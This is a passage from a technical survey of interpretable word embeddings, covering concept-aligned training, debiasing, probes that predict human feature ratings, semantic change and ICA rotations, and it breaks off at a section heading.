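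The small share of pushed values is weak evidence by itself, because the method is meant to move the other words too. The freedom in GloVe's axes is a better reason. Each row of the invertible matrix A described earlier has 300 free numbers and determines one new dimension. An average group has about 111 words. If their vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a row of A can be chosen to give the words any 111 values. For most groups, then, choosing the axes well could produce high values without worsening the fit.

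That leaves some room for conflict, because A also changes the context vectors, which the new cost acts on too, and it usually changes the cosines. Even if a row suits the 111 group words, it may not give sensible values to the rest of the vocabulary.

A comparison by the same team suggests that it matters whether dimensions are tied to concepts during training or afterward. The team projected finished GloVe vectors onto new axes, each the average vector of a thesaurus group. The resulting dimensions matched human categories about as well as those tied to concepts during training, but the vectors lost most of their accuracy on analogies. Training with the concepts allowed the other values to adjust, which this simple projection did not.

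### Two concepts on one dimension

Imparting uses only the positive half of each dimension. *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) assigns a second group of words to the negative half, so 300 dimensions can represent 600 concepts. Its method, BiImp, works with word2vec. It usually pairs groups at random and redraws any pair that shares a word, because training would otherwise push that word in both directions.

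The push towards negative values should mirror the push towards positive ones, so the loss term should be g(−x). The printed formula instead rewards low values by g(x). Taken literally, this means the push would grow without limit as the value fell, so the formula probably contains an error.

They compared the two halves by scoring the interpretability of each with a version of the earlier test against human-made word categories. Higher scores mean greater interpretability.

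| | Positive half | Negative half |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, unchanged | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Imparting, one direction | 57.5 | 11.4 |
| BiImp, k = 0.1 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| BiImp, k = 0.2 | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| BiImp, k = 1 | 52.9 | 57.8 |

One-directional imparting leaves the negative half about as unreadable as before. The rows also differ in that the one-directional version uses GloVe and Roget's Thesaurus, while BiImp uses word2vec and groups from WordNet. But when Şenel and colleagues compared one and two directions within word2vec, they again found that using two produced a large gain in the negative half and only a small loss in the positive. BiImp matched ordinary word2vec on similarity and analogies only when k was 0.2 or less, so its best scores come with worse performance on those tasks.

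The two halves of a dimension can also hold opposite concepts, which makes the dimension a scale. Şenel and colleagues built a scale from "male" to "female" and compared the positions of professions on it with human ratings of how stereotyped those professions are. The positions agreed with the ratings more closely than the usual measure, which uses the direction between the vectors for "he" and "she".

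They then tested whether a gender dimension helps reduce bias in a program that guesses people's occupations from short biographies. With ordinary word2vec vectors, the rate at which the program recognised an occupation differed between women and men by 9.4 percentage points on average. An existing method of removing gender bias reduced the gap to 8.7 points, and adding BiImp reduced it to 6.6. Overall accuracy fell slightly with either treatment, from 71.7% to roughly 70%.

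### Holding anchor words in place with priors

Social scientists often need one or two named dimensions rather than 300. *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors* (Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson, 2019) creates them with prior distributions, which specify before training the values a parameter is likely to take. For a gender dimension, the paper uses anchor words such as "man" and "woman". On that dimension, the prior for "man" is a narrow bell curve around 1, and the prior for "woman" is a similar curve around −1.

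Training looks for the most probable vectors given both the text and the priors. A bell-shaped prior around 1 is then equivalent to an added cost of

(x − 1)² / (2γ)

where γ is the variance of the curve. With γ at one millionth, as in their main tests, a value of 0.99 costs 50 and is practically ruled out. Imparting has no such target and only makes higher values slightly cheaper.

Hurtado Bodell and colleagues tried several priors. The strict prior also holds the anchors near zero on all other dimensions, so "brother" and "king", if both are male anchors, have practically the same vector. The weak prior lets the anchors differ freely on those dimensions. The truncated prior only requires each anchor to be on the correct side of zero on the chosen dimension. The researchers could also hold neutral words such as "the" and "of" close to zero on that dimension.

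They tested the priors on 100 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a sample of Twitter posts, and speeches in the US Congress from 1981 to 2016. The vectors had 100 dimensions, one of which was meant to represent either gender or sentiment. For each test they set aside between 213 and 275 words that were not anchors, including common first names for gender and words with known positive or negative ratings for sentiment. The score was the share of these words with values on the correct side of zero in that dimension. This is a good test of whether the dimension represents its intended concept, since the priors did not apply to the words being scored.

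More anchors improved accuracy and helped the weak prior much more than the strict one. This makes sense because each added anchor forces the strict model to treat one more word as identical to the others. The truncated prior and the neutral words sometimes helped further, but the improvement was statistically significant only for sentiment in the Congress speeches.

The team also compared their dimensions with directions computed after ordinary training by adding up differences such as "man" minus "woman". Their dimensions did as well or better in every case except gender in the Congress speeches, where the errors came largely from ambiguous names. "Madison" counted as a female name in the test, but in Congress it often refers to a founding father, and "Jordan" is also a country. The team classified these names correctly when they used the full vectors, so some information about gender was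 in the 99 dimensions other than the one chosen for it.

Priors fit easily into larger statistical models. Hurtado Bodell and colleagues combined them with a model in which word vectors change from year to year, and tracked words along the sentiment dimension. "September" became sharply more negative between 1999 and 2001, then gradually recovered. The decline began before the attacks of September 11th because the model smooths changes over time.

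### Pinning the axes without naming them

Fixing some vectors in advance does not always give the dimensions a meaning. Yrjänäinen and colleagues fix context vectors, as described earlier, to measure how uncertain an embedding is instead. This involves drawing many plausible versions of the embedding and comparing them. Without fixed vectors, a version in which "duck" is (2, 1) is as probable as one in which every sign is reversed and "duck" is (−2, −1), so the average over all versions is zero for every word.

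Yrjänäinen and colleagues trained an embedding in the ordinary way, took the last context words in the vocabulary, one for each dimension, and held them at their trained values. They found that the choice of words did not affect their results. Holding these values fixed keeps the axes the same from one draw to the next, so averaging across draws makes sense, but the dimensions are no easier to interpret than those of the first embedding. The method also allows preset values that give each coordinate a meaning, though they did not choose theirs for that purpose.

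Pinning does not worsen the vectors' fit to the text. A concept cost or an informative prior can worsen it by favouring vectors that match the names better.

Lauretig (2019), in *Identification, Interpretability, and Bayesian Word Embeddings*, fixes the axes of an embedding by giving anchor words exact positions. After training, a linear transformation and a shift place "war" at 1 and "peace" at −1 on one dimension, which then serves as a scale of belligerence. A program picks dissimilar words as anchors for the remaining dimensions, so those axes are fixed but have no intended interpretation. Hurtado Bodell and colleagues' strict prior also gives anchors exact positions, and they take its poor results as evidence against Lauretig's approach.

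### What training encourages but does not enforce

Imparting adds a cost that favours high values for a group's words on that group's dimension, but a word's value can stay low if the text gives strong enough evidence against a high one. Words outside the group can also have high values for reasons unrelated to the concept, which the cost does not penalise. The cost also does not stop information about the concept from appearing on other dimensions. The FOOD dimension is therefore one place where the embedding records a word's association with food, but there may be others.

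Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had already tried to prevent such leakage. Their version of GloVe, GN-GloVe, reserves the last coordinate for gender and adds two costs. The first pushes words that are male or female by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", apart on that coordinate. The second concerns all the other coordinates. For every gender-neutral word it adds

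(v · a)²

where a is the word's vector without the last coordinate, and v is the average difference between male and female words on those same coordinates. The cost is zero only if the word has no component along v.

Zhao and colleagues report that GN-GloVe isolates gender information in its gender coordinate. They tested the vectors in a program that decides whom a pronoun refers to, using sentences that either match or contradict stereotypes about occupations. With ordinary GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on the stereotypical sentences. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, and 16.1 when they removed the gender coordinate. Removing the coordinate narrowed the gap as expected, so the program did use it, but more than half of the original gap remained.

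Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested directly for the remaining information. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest male or female associations in ordinary GloVe, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Using GN-GloVe vectors, it predicted the association of the other 4,000 words with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.7% using ordinary GloVe. The paper does not state whether the classifier could use the gender coordinate. If it could, the result is less surprising. This doubt does not apply to another method they tested, which sets every neutral word's component along the gender direction to zero. Accuracy with that method was still 88.9%.

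Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing one direction leaves most similarities between words intact. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so the old association can still be recovered from its neighbours. A loss defined on a single direction cannot affect information spread over many words and coordinates.

The same choice now arises for large language models. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should build concepts into these models deliberately instead of trying to recover them after training. One way to do this is with a strict bottleneck, in which a model first predicts a set of named concepts and then bases its answer on them alone. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this guarantees the answer depends on the chosen concepts but often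 lowers accuracy, because the bottleneck discards information they do not cover. Some designs add a second, unnamed channel for the missing information, but then need extra training to keep the named concepts out of it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes room for the unnamed part from the start. It represents the model's internal vector as

Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is a vector for a known concept, and kᵢ is the probability that the concept is active. Uⱼ and uⱼ play the same roles for unknown concepts, and ε is the remainder. An added loss term compares the known concepts with labels for passages of text, much as imparting uses the thesaurus. The design includes far more unknown concepts than known ones, and the unknown concepts have no labels.

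## The case for predicting human-rated properties from trained vectors

Imparting and informative priors require people to choose the concepts before training. Property inference starts from a trained embedding, often one made for another purpose. Researchers then test which human judgements about words a small model can predict from the vectors. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take a finished embedding and a table of feature norms, and keep the words that appear in both.
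2. Set some of these words aside.
3. Fit a mapping from vectors to properties on the remaining words.
4. Apply the mapping to the vectors of the words set aside.
5. Compare the predictions with what people said about those words.

The fitted model is called a probe. Rosenfeld and Erk (2022) illustrate the idea in *An analysis of property inference methods* with "cat", "truck" and "dog". Suppose we know the properties of cats and trucks but not of dogs. Writers use "dog" much more like "cat" than like "truck", so a probe would correctly infer that a dog is an animal, is a pet and has claws, but would also wrongly infer that it meows.

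### Three tables of human judgements

Most of this research relies on one of three sets of norms, which *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) describes and compares.

| | Words | Properties | What a value records | Cells with a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 concrete nouns | 2,526 | how many of 30 people listed the property | about 0.5% |
| Buchanan | 4,436, of which 70% are nouns | 3,981 | the share of people who listed it | about 0.4% |
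| Binder | 535 nouns, verbs and adjectives | 65 | average rating from 0 to 6 | nearly all |

For the McRae norms, people wrote down whatever properties came to mind. Of the 30 people who described "knife", 19 called it a utensil, 14 said it is dangerous and 11 called it a weapon. An empty cell means that few or no people listed the property, though it may still be true of the thing. The Buchanan norms work similarly but cover about eight times as many words.

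In 2016, Jeffrey Binder and colleagues instead chose 65 features and had crowd workers rate every word on each. The features represent kinds of experience that the brain has specialised systems for processing, such as Taste, Motion, Pain and Communication. The ratings measure how relevant each kind of experience is to a word. For example, "dog" averages 5.4 for Vision and 0.4 for Cognition, while "love" averages 0.8 for Vision and 4.5 for Cognition. A high rating for Color means that the thing has a characteristic colour, but does not indicate which one.

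### A probe for one property

The simplest probe multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a weight and adds the results. The fictional vectors used earlier for "duck", "swan" and "spoon" show how it works. Suppose we know that swans have wings (1) and spoons do not (0), and want a prediction for ducks. In the original version, "swan" is (1, 2) and "spoon" is (2, −1), so the weights a and b must satisfy

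a + 2b = 1 and 2a − b = 0

The solution is a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. "Duck" is (2, 1), so its predicted value is 0.2×2 + 0.4×1 = 0.8, which is much closer to a swan's value than to a spoon's. With hundreds of training words, no weights fit them all exactly, so researchers usually choose the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors.

Refitting the probe on the rotated and stretched versions of these vectors gives different weights but the same prediction.

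| | Original | Rotated | First axis tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "has wings" | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.07, 0.4) |
| Prediction for "duck" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An ordinary least-squares probe gives the same predictions when refitted after any invertible linear change to the vectors, as long as the training words determine its weights uniquely. This is an advantage over the direction from "swan" to "spoon", which put "duck" on the spoon's side after the stretch.

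The weights also show why we can't learn from a successful probe what a single dimension measures, such as the 57th number in the list for "nurse". "Has wings" corresponds to a direction that uses both coordinates, and the first coordinate has a positive weight in one version and a negative weight in another. A probe on a 300-dimensional embedding has 300 weights for each property, and usually many of them matter. Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, therefore reserve the word "feature" for the interpretable properties and say that the embedding's own dimensions cannot be labeled with specific meanings.

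The oldest method that Rosenfeld and Erk discuss does not use separate coordinates at all. Johns and Jones proposed it in 2012 as a model of how people learn new words from context. To predict a property of a new word e, it adds up the property's values for familiar words c, weighted by similarity:

v(e) = Σ_c v(c) · cos(c, e)^λ

When λ is large, only the most similar words have much effect on the result. In the original version of the fictional vectors, "duck" has a cosine of 0.80 with "swan" and 0.60 with "spoon". If only swans have wings and only spoons are found in kitchens, "duck" gets 0.80 for wings and 0.60 for kitchens when λ is 1. When λ is 10, the value for wings is 18 times the value for kitchens. After the stretch, the cosine is 0.91 with "swan" and 0.95 with "spoon", so the value for kitchens is higher.

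Comparing whole vectors also works poorly when a property doesn't follow general similarity. A tiger resembles a zebra more than a firearm, but tigers and firearms are both dangerous. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) uses such properties to compare classifiers, which can weight individual dimensions, with a method that uses only whole-vector similarity. If a classifier succeeds where the similarity method fails, it must be using information more specific than a word's overall similarity to other words.

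### Predicting many properties at once

A separate probe for each of the 65 features would have to estimate 300 weights from about 500 words. It would be likely to overfit, matching chance patterns in the training words and predicting poorly for new ones. Separate probes would also ignore relationships between features, such as the fact that most things with a face also have a body. Partial least squares regression addresses both problems by predicting all the features together from a small number of intermediate values.

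It first looks for a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and a weighted sum of the properties that vary together as strongly as possible across the training words. The first pair might roughly separate living things from objects. The method then removes what this pair accounts for, finds another pair, and continues until it has k of them. Finally, it predicts all the properties from the k sums. Rosenfeld and Erk write this as

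X = TPᵀ, Y = UQᵀ, U = Tβ

where X holds the word vectors and Y the properties, one word per row. T and U hold each word's values on the k sums, and β converts one set of values into the other. The prediction for a new vector x is xPβQᵀ.

The other common method is a neural network with one hidden layer. Each of its k hidden units computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and passes it through a curve, such as tanh, that flattens at high and low values. Each predicted property is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error. Because of the curve, a property no longer corresponds exactly to one direction in the embedding.

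Herasimchyk and colleagues show that the two methods are closely related, since replacing the curve with a straight line turns the network into another form of linear regression limited to k intermediate values. They tested both on vectors from BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018. The best k was 25 for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. Earlier researchers often used a k between 50 and 300, and Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute much of the reported difference between the methods to the resulting overfitting.

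| | Score | Partial least squares | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | F1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Buchanan | F1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Binder | rank correlation | 0.74 | 0.71 |

F1 here compares the ten properties the model ranks highest for a word with the properties people listed. If people listed 13, a score of 0.25 means that about three of the ten are right. Binder's table needs a different measure because every word has a rating for every feature, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable. Herasimchyk and colleagues also argue, based on control baselines, that a good score doesn't show that the vectors contain the property.

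### What can be learned from vectors left as they are

Predicting human-rated properties from trained vectors leaves the vectors unchanged, so it avoids the loss of accuracy on other tasks that can result from fixing the dimensions' meanings in advance. It also works on embeddings that are too expensive to retrain or whose training text is unavailable. Its results describe the vectors that other programs use, whereas findings about a specially trained interpretable embedding may not hold for the ordinary one.

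Researchers can also choose the property after the embedding is finished. If they become interested in pain, for example, they need pain ratings for a few hundred words, but they don't need to rebuild the embedding. A good probe fitted to those ratings can estimate the property for the rest of the vocabulary.

The best argument for the method, though, is that its results may be surprising. An ordinary embedding is trained without ratings, so if a probe can predict Taste from it but not Slow, that is a finding about the vectors, and perhaps about what people can learn from language alone. By contrast, when imparting gives "award" a high value on its JUDGMENT dimension, we learn little, because the training was designed to produce that value.

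### Which properties the vectors predict best

Psychologists became interested in the method because of this last question. Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, trained six embeddings, using three methods on each of two corpora, and predicted Binder's 65 features from them. Utsumi predicted the ratings for each of the 535 words using a mapping fitted on the other 534. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.63, but the same features tended to be predicted well with every embedding.

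Features related to causes, thinking, social life and attention generally had correlations above 0.7 in the best version. Most features of the senses, movement, space and time had lower correlations, although some, such as Shape, Texture and Sound, were predicted as well as the abstract ones. Utsumi took this as evidence that people can acquire much of their abstract knowledge through language but need experience for much of the rest.

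Emotional features were harder to predict than social and cognitive ones, which was surprising because programs had long been able to detect positive and negative sentiment in text. Utsumi suggested that people learn about emotions more from having them than from reading about them. A later study by Utsumi complicated this by finding that every kind of feature except emotion was harder to predict for abstract words than for concrete ones (recounted in Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025, *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*).

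Chersoni and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten embeddings, including BERT, using partial least squares at k = 30. Their average correlations were higher, ranging from 0.69 for GloVe to 0.77 for BERT and for a version of Skip-Gram that used grammatical links. They also checked whether a word could be identified from its predicted ratings. With BERT, the right word was the closest match among all 534 words 30% of the time and among the ten closest 76% of the time.

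Cognition, causal and social features were again predicted best, along with Taste, while space and time features were again hard to predict. Results varied within each group. Fast was much easier to predict than Slow, negative emotions were easier than positive ones, and Loud, Music and Speech were predicted very well. Chersoni and colleagues averaged the separate vectors that BERT computes for each occurrence of a word. These averaged vectors showed no clear difference from the older embeddings in which kinds of feature they predicted best.

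A probe can learn from text that bananas have a characteristic colour without learning that they are yellow, so two results that seem to conflict can both be right. Chersoni and colleagues found Color among the best predicted visual features, and Binder's raters had scored that feature by judging whether a thing has a characteristic colour. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous*, as Carter and colleagues summarise it, found that classifiers did badly on properties such as "is yellow" and well on those related to function and behaviour.

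The choice of words can affect prediction as much as the choice of property. Carter and colleagues studied brightness, which earlier studies had found hard to predict. On nouns from Binder's list, R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that the predictions account for, was at most 0.23. On about 45 nouns for which brightness is important, such as "charcoal" and "diamond", it reached 0.60 with vectors from a large version of BERT, but only 0.09 with word2vec. Many of Binder's nouns, such as "advantage", have no particular brightness, so a probe has little to detect.

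Including abstract nouns in the word list can inflate a probe's score. For the relevance of shape, R² was 0.83 when the list included abstract nouns but at most 0.72 for concrete nouns alone. Abstract things have no shape, so a probe that only separates abstract from concrete words gets a good score on the mixed list.

### Using the features to examine a classifier

Chersoni and colleagues also used the predicted features to study word classifiers. They trained one classifier on the original vectors and another on the 65 predicted features, then looked at which features had the largest weights in the second. For living versus non-living things, these were Face, Body, Human, Speech and Biomotion. For cooking verbs, they were Taste, Temperature, Smell, Head and Practice.

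English speakers can say both "the man broke the vase" and "the vase broke", but they can't do the same with "buy". A less obvious result was that temperature was among the five most important features for recognising verbs like "break". Chersoni and colleagues attribute this to the many such verbs that involve heating and cooling.

The weights belong to the second classifier, and the first may reach its answers differently. But Chersoni and colleagues found that words the first classifier correctly placed in a class shared more of that class's top features than words it wrongly placed there. This makes the features a plausible description of what the first classifier uses, but nobody changed a feature in the vectors to see whether the answers changed.

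The 65 features also overlap more than their separate names suggest. With k = 30, all 65 predictions for a word are combinations of the same 30 numbers, so at least some of the predicted features can't vary independently of the others.

### Named directions from a few keywords

For a single topic, a researcher can do without norms. A keyword classifier needs only a few words that belong to the topic and some random words as negative examples. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b, and gives each word x in the vocabulary a score between 0 and 1:

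p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

The researcher looks at the highest-scoring words, adds those that fit the topic to the positive examples and those that don't to the negative examples, and trains again. After a few rounds, w is a direction named after the topic, and its scores can serve as a new coordinate alongside the old ones.

Such a classifier gives high scores to "cigarettes" and "smokers", for example, when it starts from "smoking", "smoker" and "tobacco". If someone has aligned the English embedding with a German one, so that translations have similar vectors, the same weights also give high scores to "Rauchen" and "Zigaretten". Different keywords can bring out different senses of a word, even though the word has only one vector. "Bat" with "animal" and "fly" leads to "mammal" and "insect", while "bat" with "play" and "run" leads to "playing" and "game".

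These classifiers involve more human choice than a probe trained on norms, because the researcher decides what belongs to the topic while looking at the scores. The final direction partly reflects those decisions, so the classifiers are better suited to building word lists than to discovering what an embedding contains. They might, for example, help lengthen the Italian lists that Maisto found too short for a domain matrix.

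### Describing how meanings change

The distance between a word's vectors from two periods can show that its use has changed, but not how. In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) first translate the vectors into Binder's features, so that each part of the change corresponds to a named feature.

They used a historical corpus of American English and BERT vectors of 768 numbers to train a linear mapping and a network with four hidden layers on Binder's 535 words. The linear mapping had a mean squared error of about 0.57, which is a typical error of about three quarters of a point on the scale from 0 to 6. The network's mean squared error was 0.65 or more. The reported errors are slightly optimistic because each is the lowest that the model reached on the test words during training.

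The team first checked whether the translation preserved information about change. In a standard test, people had scored how much 37 English words changed in meaning between 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. In the best linear version, distances between the translated vectors had a rank correlation of 0.667 with these scores, compared with 0.645 in the best untranslated version. With only 37 words, the difference is no real evidence of an improvement, but the result suggests that the translation lost little. With the network, the correlation never exceeded 0.59. Methods that also used dictionaries or extra training on word senses reached 0.774.

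Oda and colleagues then subtracted each word's average feature values in the 1910s from its averages in the 2000s, for 8,570 words. "Plane" rose on Motion, Audition and Path as the aircraft sense became more common than the flat-surface sense. "Terrific" rose on Pleasant and Happy and fell on Harm, Unpleasant and Fearful. It ranked first among all the words for its rise on either of the two positive features. "Brilliant" hardly changed, which makes sense because it already meant "splendid" by the 18th century.

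To find common types of change, Oda and colleagues took the 500 words that had changed most and summarised their many features with a few sparse combinations. One combination consisted mainly of sound features, and "bluegrass" scored high on it because the name of a grass had become the name of a kind of music. Another concerned people, and "explorer" fell on it because of the web browser Internet Explorer. From the feature values alone, a reader might have guessed that explorers had become less human, so the researchers checked example sentences.

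They also report that about 75% of words shifted in a negative direction and only about half in a positive one, and conclude that negative change is more common. The scoring makes this result more likely, because a word counts as shifting negatively if any of seven negative features rises, but as shifting positively only if one of two positive features does.

The descriptions depend on the mapping as well as the vectors. Binder's raters judged words as people understood them in the 2010s, and Oda and colleagues apply the mapping trained on those ratings to sentences a century older. No one collected such ratings in the 1910s, so researchers cannot directly check the predicted values for that decade.

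## The case for naming the dimensions that training produced

A probe for Pain or Taste uses the whole vector, so it doesn't show what each dimension means. To find out what GloVe's 57th dimension measures, researchers can compare it with lists of related words and see whether one list stands out. If none does, they can use a program to find axes for the same vectors that are easier to name. Neither method requires choosing concepts before training, so the results may include concepts that researchers would not have chosen.

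### Comparing dimensions with human categories

Şenel and colleagues built SEMCAT, their set of 110 word categories, from vocabulary lists written for teaching. They dropped lists whose words share only a part of speech and very specific lists, such as good luck symbols. That left 6,559 words, with an average of 91 per category. The categories group words more by everyday association than by strict classification. "Cooking", for example, includes "bake", "dough" and "grill".

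For each dimension and category, they compared the values of the category's words with those of all other words. They measured the difference with the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two bell-shaped distributions is

D = ¼ ln[¼ (σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2)] + ¼ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the rest. The first term is zero when the standard deviations are equal, and the second when the means are equal.

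Their example is the "car" category on the 133rd dimension. The means hardly differ there (−0.08 for car words and −0.04 for the vocabulary), but the standard deviation is 0.15 for car words and 0.35 for the vocabulary. The first part of the formula is ¼ ln 1.91, or 0.161, and the second is only 0.003, for a total of about 0.16. If both standard deviations were 0.35, the means would have to be 0.40 apart to produce the same distance.

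So the dimension carries information about car words, which have similar, middling values, but "car" would still be a poor name for it. If the values follow a bell curve, about a third of the vocabulary lies within 0.15 of −0.08, and a reader who looked at the words with the highest and lowest values would probably find few car words among them.

Some dimensions had an obvious candidate for a name, such as the 2nd, which was mainly about sciences. But the 45th combined sciences with housing and rooms, and the 6th had weak links to many categories. Mathematics was concentrated in a few dimensions, while animals and tools were scattered over many. Metals had the largest total distance and pirates the smallest, but this partly reflects how alike the words in each category are. A tight cluster of words has a narrow spread on most axes, whichever axes one uses, so a high total doesn't mean that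 there is a metals dimension.

Şenel and colleagues tested the distances by computing them from 60% of each category's words and using them as weights to find the other 40%. The 25 largest weights per category worked better than the category's average vector. The labels therefore capture real information about the categories, but a typical category needs many dimensions.

The dimensions came out in a different order in the second training run, so a label like "sciences" for the 2nd dimension applies only to the first run.

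### Rotating the axes before naming them

Since the original axes are largely arbitrary, rotating them might gather a scattered category onto one axis. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, asked how much a rotation can achieve. Zobnin scaled every word vector to length 1 and scored the interpretability of axis k as

Iₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

where wᵢₖ is the value of word i on that axis. The score is high if similar words have similar values. To get the total for all axes, add up wᵢₖwⱼₖ over k first. That sum is just the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, so the total is

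Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

This depends only on the cosines between words, which no rotation changes. By this measure, a rotation can make one axis more interpretable only by making others less so.

The fictional vectors for "duck", "swan" and "spoon", scaled to length 1, illustrate the trade-off. The last column uses principal axes. Singular value decomposition finds these by choosing the first axis to have the highest possible score, then choosing the second in the same way, and so on.

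| | Original | Earlier rotation | Principal axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.18, 0.98) | (1, 0) |
| swan | (0.45, 0.89) | (−0.45, 0.89) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| spoon | (0.89, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Score of first axis | 3.4 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Score of second axis | 1.6 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first principal axis has the highest score in the table, but all three words are well above zero on it, so it would be hard to name. Şenel and colleagues point out that a measure computed from the embedding itself might not agree with human judgement.

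Zobnin also rotated several published Russian embeddings onto their principal axes. In two of them, the first axis picked out function words such as prepositions and conjunctions. Other axes picked out foreign words, surnames, fairy-tale characters and the vocabulary of Wikipedia's discussion pages.

The fixed total is less of an obstacle than it seems, because it counts every pair of words, while people name an axis after the few words at its ends. In 2017, Sungjoon Park and colleagues proposed a method that uses this difference. It borrows from factor analysis, a statistical technique common in psychology, to look for axes that leave only a few large values in each row or column of the table of vectors. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes this as a rotation that loses no information. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) objects that the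 transformation is not orthogonal and so does not fully preserve the structure of the space. Both can be right, because factor analysts also use the word "rotation" when the new axes are not at right angles to each other. Such a change is reversible, so it loses no information, but it alters the cosines.

### Separating mixed features

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for separating mixed signals, such as the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. Applied to an embedding, it treats each coordinate as a mixture of unknown features and tries to separate them. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) describes the steps.

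1. Subtract the average vector from every word, so that each coordinate averages zero.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means finding uncorrelated axes and rescaling each so that its variance is 1.
3. Find the directions along which the values look least like a bell curve.

The last step works because a mixture of independent features is closer to a bell curve than the features themselves are. If a feature such as "is a kind of car" is near zero for most words and high for a few, its kurtosis is far above 3, the value for a bell curve. Mixing two such independent features equally halves the excess over 3, and mixing 300 reduces it to a three-hundredth. Şenel and colleagues found that 255 of GloVe's 300 dimensions were statistically indistinguishable from bell curves, as one would expect if each dimension mixed many features.

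ICA also deals with the arbitrary matrix A, which can change the vectors without changing how well they fit the text. After whitening, versions of the vectors that differ by such a matrix differ only by a rotation, and step 3 chooses its directions from the data. The result should therefore be the same for every A, apart from the order and sign of the axes and some chance variation in the search.

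Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, tested this with translation. They used fastText embeddings, which are similar to word2vec, and tried to match English words with their translations in five other languages. A standard method, which uses known translations to rotate one language's vectors onto another's, was right 78% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 20% when they first scrambled each language's vectors with a random rotation and rescaling. ICA was right 43% of the time with or without the scrambling. The drawback is that whitening, a step in ICA, stretches the space, so the cosines are no longer those of the original embedding.

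Yamagiwa and colleagues named each axis after its highest-scoring word. In a 300-dimensional Skip-Gram embedding, "ferrari" had high values on the axes [cars] and [italian], and "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese]. They then scored the consistency of each axis's top five words by comparing their distances from each other with their distances from a random intruder word. The average score was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax (a rotation from factor analysis) and 1.13 for principal axes. These three versions of the whitened vectors differ only by rotation, and Zobnin's measure would give every axis in them the same score if applied to the whitened vectors as they are. ICA's advantage is therefore in the top words, which people use to choose a name.

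This score comes from distances in the embedding, but Musil and Mareček also ran a word intrusion test with people. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on a billion words, mostly from news, and tested both ends of every axis. Three annotators each saw four top words and one intruder.

| | Original word2vec axes | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, average annotator | 31% | 42% |
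| Intruder found by all three | 9% | 19% |

Random guessing would find 20% of the intruders. The ICA axes could not have reached 100%, because most of them had a distinctive group of words at only one end. If people always found the intruder at that end and guessed at the other, they would score 60%. People therefore found the ICA axes easier to read than the originals, but many remained unclear.

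### Dimensions nobody thought to list

Some of the interpretable axes represent categories that a researcher choosing the dimensions in advance would probably not have included. One of Musil and Mareček's components represented the surnames of famous people called David, a group that Roget's Thesaurus doesn't have. Others separated kinds of number, with one component for years, one for basketball scores and one for percentages.

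Musil and Mareček concede that such components may not be very useful in general, but the components show how the embedding organises information, and therefore what the corpus was like. News articles, for example, often report scores and percentages and give people's full names. Similarly, developers who found a component that clearly separated words by gender could see that a program might misuse gender information. A table with columns fixed in advance can reveal a bias only if someone thought to include a column for it.

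The components can also be combined. In vectors trained on fiction, one component had high values for words for sounds and another for words for animals. When Musil and Mareček multiplied the two values for each word, the highest products included "growl", "barking" and "purr". The product of the components for clothing and armies was high for "fatigues", "uniforms" and "insignia". These examples are hand-picked, but none of the animal sounds was among the top 15 animal words, which suggests that the names describe more than the few words they were based on.

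ICA makes its components only as independent as the data allow. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studies the dependence that remains between them. ICA also can't produce more components than the embedding has dimensions, so a 300-dimensional embedding yields at most 300 components to name.

### Codes with few non-zero values

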